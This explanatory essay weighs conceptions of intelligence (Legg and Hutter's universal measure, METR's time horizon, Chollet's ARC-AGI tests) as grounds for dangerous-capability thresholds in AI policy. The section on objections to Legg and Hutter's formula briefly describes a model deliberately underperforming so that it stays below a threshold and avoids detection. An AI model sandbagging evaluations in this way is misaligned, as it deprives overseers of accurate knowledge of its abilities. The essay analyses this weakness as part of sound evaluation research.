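# Which conception of intelligence should define dangerous capability thresholds for AI

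## What capability thresholds are and why they need a definition of capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards, or a halt. The abilities are mostly dangerous ones, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing AI research well enough to speed up the development of AI itself. Developers test new models for these abilities, usually before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add further protections before going ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such arrangements "if-then commitments".

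AI companies began to publish these rules in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve company policies in existence by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, such as limits on who gets access. Eleven describe protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control. Nine set conditions for calling off a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development altogether. Some companies set several levels. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches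 "Critical" needs them during development.

A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. The industry body Frontier Model Forum explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers usually put safeguards in place and then do a second check on whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further.

Governments have started to build on the company rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests, so a third party can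 hardly tell whether a model has crossed one.

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

People often confuse capability thresholds with two related concepts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard account of the difference.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which extra rules apply. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the law classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

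Developers can forecast training compute before there is a model to test, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed those models. It is unclear from the disclosure how many of them exceeded even 10²⁵. Koessler and colleagues want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and never as the grounds for deciding that a model may go ahead.

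A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might require that a new system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. People ultimately care about this risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Aviation regulators have a long record of failures to draw on, while Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points to frontier AI's lack of historical data and the chance of unprecedented failures.

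Capability thresholds are a compromise. Ability is closer to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues would set them in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit, and make that level the capability threshold.

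Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold and use the risk threshold to justify it. In practice, this justification is often missing. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down because OpenAI does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition.

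### The chain from score to harm

Evaluators infer a model's capabilities from its test scores rather than observing them directly. From those capabilities, they infer how much harm someone could do with the model, or the model could do alone. A threshold is only as reliable as the weaker of these two inferences.

The step from ability to harm is the easier one to write down. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use this formula for each route that an attack could take:

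expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate it with and without AI and add up the differences across all the routes. Then they multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify creates more risk than one that only vetted customers can use. If an attack has several phases that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of each phase's chance of success, given that the earlier phases succeeded.

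That product makes the answer very sensitive to judgments about ability. In an imaginary attack with five phases, an attacker with AI help who has a 60% chance of success at each phase completes the whole attack about 8% of the time, while one with an 80% chance at each phase completes it about 33% of the time. So an evaluator who misjudges the model's help by those twenty percentage points per phase misjudges the expected harm by a factor of about four.

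The figures for each phase come largely from test scores, and interpreting those scores requires a definition of intelligence. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of expert virology questions. One evaluator takes the score to mean that the model has stored many facts about viruses, while another takes it to mean that the model can reason its way through laboratory problems. The two readings give much the same chance of success in a phase where a novice mainly lacks information, but very different chances in a phase where something goes wrong that no textbook describes. The evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which reading is right, and so needs a view of what ability is and how far success on some tasks carries over to others.

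*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, for example, that policymakers care less about a system's score on one mathematical benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure its construct. Construct validity is the evidence that a score reflects that attribute. Criterion validity is whether the score also predicts results outside the test, in actual use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts it as one of several kinds of evidence for or against construct validity. A test can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that authors state how they mean a score to be read and which decision it should inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

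Capability thresholds need a definition of capability because evaluators mostly can't test directly whether a model can do the dangerous thing. No laboratory will let a novice build a real biological weapon to find out how much a chatbot helps, so evaluators use written questions, supervised trials with harmless substitutes, and parts of the full task. Cybersecurity allows much more realistic tests. Anterola and colleagues draw on one in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, but they call even this a proxy, not a direct estimate of success in actual crime. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. The less a test resembles the dangerous act, the more the conclusion depends on a theory of how performance on the test relates to the ability to carry out the act.

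The theory also has to specify whose ability a threshold measures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often leave unclear whether they concern the model alone or the model combined with a user and a setting. For example, the meaning of "can automate attacks on hardened targets" depends on whether the user is a novice or a professional.

### Three uses that may need different measures

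A threshold can have at least three purposes, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another.

The most familiar purpose of a capability threshold is to detect a specific danger that has already been described. A narrow test is best for this, one as close to the danger as ethics and cost allow. Developers often set this kind of threshold below the level at which a model would be dangerous, to leave time to prepare. This is why METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and still find it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

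No one can write a test for a dangerous ability that no one has thought of, but a general measure that tends to move when new abilities arrive might give early warning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that progress in AI comes mainly from training systems to predict text better, so developers should track how well their models predict. Pachocki expects further improvement on that measure to bring transformative new capabilities, but admits to not knowing which: "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted by the forum writer Davidmanheim in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). If such a measure gave a warning, developers could not tell from it whether the danger was, for example, an engineered virus or a cyberattack, so they would not know which experts to consult.

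Some people want thresholds for a third purpose, to limit the general pace of development. Pachocki also suggests that developers adopt common limits and stop at each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures for pacing and says they should help to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

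A measure used to pace AI development has to let rival companies compare their results and be hard to cheat, but it does not have to indicate any particular danger. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see little problem in prediction scores being detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, because they think AI progress should slow down now in any case, given poor security and unsolved problems in controlling AI systems. They worry more that a company could manipulate the score, or could keep making its models stronger in the later stages of training, which the score does not cover. For a biological weapons threshold, the connection to the danger would matter more, because a score unrelated to biology would be a bad trigger however hard it was to manipulate.

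The pace of AI progress need not be a property of any one model. To track it, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on the share of AI research that AI performs, human oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about the company's trajectory.

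### Four conceptions of intelligence and three imaginary systems

Four competing conceptions of intelligence could supply the missing definition. The goal-achievement conception defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The skill-acquisition conception defines it as efficiency in learning, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The ability-factor conception comes from human testing and describes intelligence as a set of statistical dimensions behind people's test scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies this approach to AI. In the prediction conception, which Pachocki's proposal relies on, a system's intelligence is reflected in how well it predicts text it has not seen.

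These four conceptions give different verdicts when a system's strengths are uneven, though they might give the same verdict on a system that is excellent all round. The comparison below uses three imaginary systems.

System A recalls 95% of the expert facts evaluators ask for across many fields, but it solves 20% of puzzles of a kind it has not seen before.

**System B** recalls only 40% of the same facts. After a few worked examples, it solves 90% of the unfamiliar puzzles.

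**System C** is middling on both facts and puzzles. It stands out on long tasks, where its performance depends on tools. It can finish tasks that take a human expert 20 hours when it has tools, but only tasks that take the expert 2 hours when it doesn't.

Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards for any system that can complete ten hours of expert work. System C crosses that threshold only with its tools, though the model is the same either way.

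## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known version of the goal-achievement conception. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and concluded from what these had in common that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat, a chess computer or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter wanted one measure for all of these, so they left out everything specific to human senses, language or culture, and then expressed the definition as a formula.

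### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every machine understands instructions, just as animal researchers use treats because animals don't. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The goal has no separate term because the environment already determines what earns a reward.

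The agent's score is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, while a long random string does not.
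- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because infinitely many of them can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, and IQ tests count 10 as correct, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights ensure that an agent that favors simple explanations does better on average.

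Take two imaginary environments, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5, and two agents.

| | Environment 1 (K = 3, weight 1/8) | Environment 2 (K = 5, weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X's reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.116 |
| Agent Y's reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | about 0.094 |

Agent X's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, and Agent Y's is 0.5/8 + 1.0/32. Agent Y ranks lower even though it earns all the available reward in the more complex environment and half of it in the simple one.

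A complex environment isn't always hard. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that is very easy because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. But if environment 2 is also the harder one, as Agent X's poor result there suggests, the formula gives the lower rank to the agent that mastered the harder problem.

### What the average hides

Suppose the task in environment 2 is to break into a bank's network. A regulator who set a capability threshold at a score of 0.1 would require stronger safeguards for Agent X, which can hardly do it, but not for Agent Y, which always succeeds.

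The problem is far worse for realistic tasks, because the weights shrink so fast as complexity grows. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance on those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. Any useful simulation of a corporate network or a virology laboratory would take vastly more bits to describe, so its weight would be less than one part in a million trillion trillion. A model could go from hopeless to perfect at such a task without visibly changing its score.

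Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would have very low universal intelligence, below that of a crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They think this is the right result, since they want to measure generality and Deep Blue could only play chess. But the same measure would be unsuitable for a capability threshold, because a system that could only design pathogens would score about as badly as Deep Blue.

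A high score would therefore be good evidence that a system is broadly capable, and so probably dangerous in several ways, but a low score would not be evidence that it is safe. A regulator could keep the idea of achieving goals but drop the average, and instead set a separate limit on V for each environment that matters. This would also remove the weights, which are the least supported part of the theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

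### Three objections to the formula

Critics often object that nobody can compute the score, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people check for many and accept some doubt. If the definition of randomness were a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a version that evaluators can run. The reply seems good enough, since every test of ability covers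 only a sample of what it is meant to measure.

The choice of reference machine, the machine that runs the programs, is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K is undefined until someone chooses a machine. The choice hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a string, because switching machines adds at most the length of a translation program. But a difference of a few bits can change how agents rank. If another machine needed 5 bits for environment 1 and 3 bits for environment 2, Agent X would score about 0.041 and Agent Y about 0.141, reversing their order.

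*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On a reference machine that gives this environment a very short program, the environment outweighs all the others, so an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter's ideal agent, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter call the score, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

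Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but Leike and Hutter knew of no principled way to say which machines are natural. They describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. They also considered requiring a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The weights used in a threshold are therefore a policy decision. A company that disliked its model's ranking could propose a different machine, and the regulator would have no theoretical grounds to refuse.

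Others object that the score ignores how an agent succeeds. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and many people feel that such a machine has no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that this doesn't matter to them, because a machine that solves a huge range of problems is powerful whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. They are right as far as harm is concerned, because a hospital whose records have been encrypted is no better off if the attacking model recalled the method from its training data.

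However, their reply depends on the range being huge. A real test has a finite list of tasks, and an agent can do well by memorizing the answers and be useless elsewhere. Even the ideal score has a similar weakness. Leike and Hutter show that a program can come very close to the best agent's score by storing that agent's moves for the first steps and repeating an arbitrary move afterwards, because later rewards count for so little. So evaluators who use a finite test do need to know how the model succeeded, or they can't tell whether it would succeed outside the test.

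An evaluator who sees only results also can't tell inability from deliberate failure. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns the worst possible agent into the best. An evaluator would probably notice a model that did far worse than chance, but a model that aimed for a mediocre score would be harder to catch, and it would not trigger a threshold based on achieved results.

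### A practical measure: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a similar but more practical measure. It uses tasks in place of environments, success in place of reward, and the time a skilled person needs for a task in place of program length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

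To calculate it, METR first gives people with relevant expertise a set of tasks and times them. The original set combined two existing collections, named RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new shorter tasks, and consisted largely of software work. METR then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. For an imaginary model with a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 20% on a 16-hour task and 10% on a 36-hour task.

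The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though the model itself may take only minutes. It covers only the kinds of task in the test, so it doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in that time.

Time horizon suits capability thresholds better than Legg and Hutter's formula in one respect. The formula gives complex environments almost no weight, while a model can reach a long horizon only by succeeding at long tasks. But time horizon still averages over tasks of similar length, so a model that fails most ten-hour tasks could still complete the one that a terrorist needs.

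The 50% figure is a convention, and a threshold might need a different one. A criminal who can easily try again doesn't need a reliable tool, because with a 10% chance of success per attempt, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone who can make only one attempt at a complicated laboratory procedure needs much better odds. On the imaginary model's curve, 99% reliability would correspond to tasks of about two and a half minutes, which helps to explain why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

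### How far to trust the figures

In its update of November 20, 2026, METR estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Frontier models had time horizons of about one hour in March 2025, when METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months.

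The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons, mainly because uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. If it also accounted for the people who failed, the horizons would rise by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual experts differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger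 people on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

A shift by a factor of 2.3 would turn 27 hours into anything from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of growth, that factor equals about four months of progress, which a company can allow for when it uses the horizon to plan when its safeguards must be ready. A regulator would find it harder to enforce a legal limit of, say, 20 hours, because the company could reasonably dispute the human times.

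The time humans need for a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Elsewhere the assumption held up fairly well. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for claims about the early years of the trend, but it matters less for thresholds, which would be set at hours or days.

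The biggest doubt is whether the horizon carries over to actual work. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than economically valuable labor. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. Naam compared data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons one would predict for the same models from their general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

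Those predictions are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the companies didn't use METR's tasks or scoring, so 33 isn't the size of METR's error. But doubts about how long the tasks take humans can't alone explain a gap that large. If dangerous acts are as messy as ordinary research, a horizon measured on clean tasks overstates how close a model is to doing them. An attack on a live network, with staff who notice and respond, is probably at least as messy.

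### What is becoming hard to measure

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set by then. New long tasks are expensive because someone has to pay people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding fifty 32-hour tasks, with two people timed on each, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist labor and easily cost more than a million dollars. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model at 27 hours today would pass 32 hours within a month. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, so human performance is becoming less useful as a ceiling for that kind of work.

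Work without a checkable answer is difficult to measure for a different reason. Developers have made models much better at code and mathematics by training them on problems that a computer can mark automatically. This kind of training is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to show. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but there is no equivalent of the 27-hour figure for these tasks. This is a problem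 for any threshold on automated AI research, which requires judgment as well as code.

### Goal achievement as a ground for thresholds

The case for this conception is that harm comes from what a system achieves. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm includes the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a test of goal achievement produces a success rate. An evaluator needs a theory to convert the results of a reasoning or knowledge test into a success rate. Even a supporter of another conception may include achievement. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and thinks prediction is the most promising, but adds the ability to benefit from predictions, because prediction alone doesn't explain what a system does with them.

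Performance-based definitions also tend to classify AI as generally intelligent earlier than other definitions do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current AI is already "artificial general intelligence" because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that it held only under the performance-based family, not under definitions based on human ability factors or skill acquisition. This is one person's scoring, and it concerns a label rather than a danger. Still, it is safer for a danger threshold to be triggered too early than too late, and a definition that counts results regardless of how the system obtained them is likely to err early.

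The main argument against such a measure is that it reveals a danger only once someone has built the right test. In theory, Legg and Hutter's sum includes every environment that a computer can simulate, but any version that people can run includes only the environments that somebody thought of, paid for and finished in time. METR's 27-hour figure comes largely from software tasks, so it gives very little evidence of whether the same model could guide a novice through a virology procedure. A horizon for biology would have to rely on harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and there would be no test for a danger that nobody has imagined.

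The conception of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is a good basis for thresholds on dangers that experts can already describe in detail, provided that evaluators look at success on each dangerous task separately instead of averaging across tasks. It can't give general warning of new dangers.

When intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals and measured with a long-task test that allows tools, System C ranks first because it can complete 20-hour tasks. The order of Systems A and B depends on whether the tasks mostly require stored facts or solving unfamiliar problems. Legg and Hutter's formula would probably put B above A, because expert facts are useless in most of the simple environments that dominate the formula's sum, and an agent has to learn each environment by acting in it.

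## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter judge a system by its results, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that a measure of intelligence should take into account how abilities were acquired, and he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a program that plays chess superbly may have almost no intelligence, while a person who learns to play passably within an hour of first seeing a board has a lot.

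### How developers buy skill

A developer can, in Chollet's word, "buy" skill, making a system better at a task without making it any better at learning. The developer can build knowledge of the task into the system. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes a program that outputs the answer, the intelligence is the engineer's. The developer can also supply so many examples that the system has seen nearly every situation that can arise. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations in a table, each with the right response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. The program barely generalizes, but it could master any video game, because the developer can generate unlimited play and fill the table as densely as necessary.

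Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the strategy game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days.

In humans, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for other things. The same inference fails for a machine that got its skill from its engineers or from a large amount of data. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to control for both.

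Chollet concedes that testing skill at a task is appropriate if that task is all one cares about. This matters for capability thresholds because a regulator who fears attacks on power grids cares specifically about a system's skill at carrying them out. Chollet objects only when someone uses the score to infer how the system would handle tasks that nobody planned for.

### The definition and the formula

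Chollet calls intelligence "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adjusts this measure for what the system already knew, how much it was shown and how far it had to generalize. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level of skill, and let H(S) be the amount of information in S. H(S | X) is the amount of information in S that X does not provide.

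- Scope is the set of tasks that count. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible environment, but Chollet thinks people have to choose a scope and recommends tasks that matter to humans.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system holds before it starts learning the task: P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that training offers and the system does not yet have. Chollet adds it up over all the training steps and divides by H(S). Irrelevant data doesn't count, and neither does repetition of what the system has absorbed. But if a slow learner needs to see something again, it counts again.
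- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is missing from both the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training: GD = H(S | training solution, initial system) / H(S). If what worked in training also works in the test, GD is zero.

The whole formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit. Roughly, the system's credit is its skill at tasks that required generalization, divided by everything it was given.

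The result depends on the choice of programming language, as Legg and Hutter's score does. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) gives an example in which the numerator of GD is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 1%. In a language that makes both a million bits longer, GD is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 100%. No program can approximate these lengths to within a fixed error. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but doesn't think the mathematics is important to it. That seems right, since the tests Chollet later built don't use the formula.

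### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose two systems learn to break into an unfamiliar kind of industrial control software. Both reach an 80% success rate, the fast learner after 10 examples and the slow learner after 10,000. Both started with 10% of the solution, generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, and ω is 1. Each example offers 4% of the information in the solution. The fast learner absorbs it, so its experience is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. The slow learner absorbs so little from each example that the same information keeps counting as new, so its experience is 10,000 × 0.04 = 400.

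| | Skill | GD | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 400 | about 0.001 |

The fast learner scores about 800 times higher, though either system could now do the same damage. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm would give the same result for both, because it has no term for how the attacker learned. The difference would matter if the manufacturer rewrote the software, because criminals might collect the ten new examples the fast learner needs in a week but might never find the 10,000 the slow learner needs.

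Suppose the comparison also includes a system whose developer built in the complete solution. It has nothing left to generalize, so its GD and its score are both zero. Chollet accepts this result because such a system has learned nothing. But a regulator who relied on the score alone would approve the only system in the comparison that was dangerous from the start.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since added two more tests. To control for priors, all three tests rely only on "core knowledge", which psychologists believe humans are born with or acquire very early. It includes knowing that objects persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, counting small numbers, and simple geometry. To control for experience, every task is different and comes with little to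 learn from. The tests therefore aim to measure what psychologists call fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) rather than crystallized ability (using knowledge already learned).

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. Chollet checked that at least one of three high-IQ people could solve each puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. A competition entry reached 55.5% later that year.

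ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the reasoning longer. A puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what symbols mean. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists resistance to brute-force search among the design goals. The average person scored 60%, and at least two people solved each task within two attempts, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize with 91.25% on the hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

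ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 of them, tested on 458 people. Players get no instructions and no stated goal, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the scoring also accounts for efficiency. For each level, the scoring divides the number of moves a typical successful human made by the number the AI made, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100, the AI gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them does not lower a model's score.

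| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | a few minutes per game |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | 3% (April 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Best AI model, late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's results table, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the top score on all three tests, tied with several other models on ARC-AGI-1.

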